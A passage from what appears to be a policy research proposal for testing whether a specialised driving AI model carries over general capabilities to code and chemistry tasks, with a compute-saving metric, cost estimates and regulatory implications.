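- a driving model trained from scratch on road video;
- a driving model that spends most of its compute on general text and images and the rest on driving;
- a general model trained only on text and images;
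- an untrained model of the same size.

They would then fine-tune all four on tasks outside driving, using the same data and budget. Harmless tasks would be enough at first, such as fixing errors in computer code and answering undergraduate chemistry questions. Flying a simulated drone would be a useful check on the method because some transfer from driving is likely. If they detected none, the method would probably be at fault.

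A driving model can't read a typed question, so the researchers would present every question as an image and give all four models the same new output layer. The untrained model would show how much a model can learn from the fine-tuning data alone. Without that comparison, the researchers might mistake what a model learned during fine-tuning for capabilities carried over from its earlier training.

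The most useful result would be the compute each model needs to reach a set score, which is how Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery. If C is the compute that a trained model needs and C₀ is what the untrained model needs, then:

saving from earlier training = 1 − C / C₀

Suppose the untrained model needs 10^20 FLOP of training to fix half the errors in a coding test. If the driving model trained from scratch needs 9 × 10^19, its earlier training saved only 10% of that compute. If the driving model with general training needs 10^18, its earlier training saved 99%, and for this purpose it is a general model. If the untrained model never reached the target, the researchers could instead compare the models' scores at the end of the compute budget.

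At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, each training run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $33,000, and fine-tuning with a further 1% of that compute would cost about $330. Training the three models three times each, to check that the results weren't a fluke, would cost about $300,000. Repeating the experiment once at 10^23 FLOP would add about $1 million. The total would be less than 2% of AISI's annual budget.

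How the results change with model size matters most. If the driving model trained from scratch stayed close to the untrained one on code and chemistry at both sizes, legislators would have good evidence for leaving such models to sector regulators. If its saving over the untrained model grew quickly with compute, a generality test based on the developer's intentions would look much less reliable, and the case for examining every very large model would be stronger.

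Even 10^23 FLOP is only a thousandth of the threshold in California's law, so researchers should eventually test a real model as well. For the carmaker's model, it would make more sense to set the budget in dollars than as a percentage of training compute, because 1% of that compute would cost about $780,000 and an attacker might have only $10,000. AISI's engineers could run the test in the carmaker's data centre so that the model's parameters never left it.
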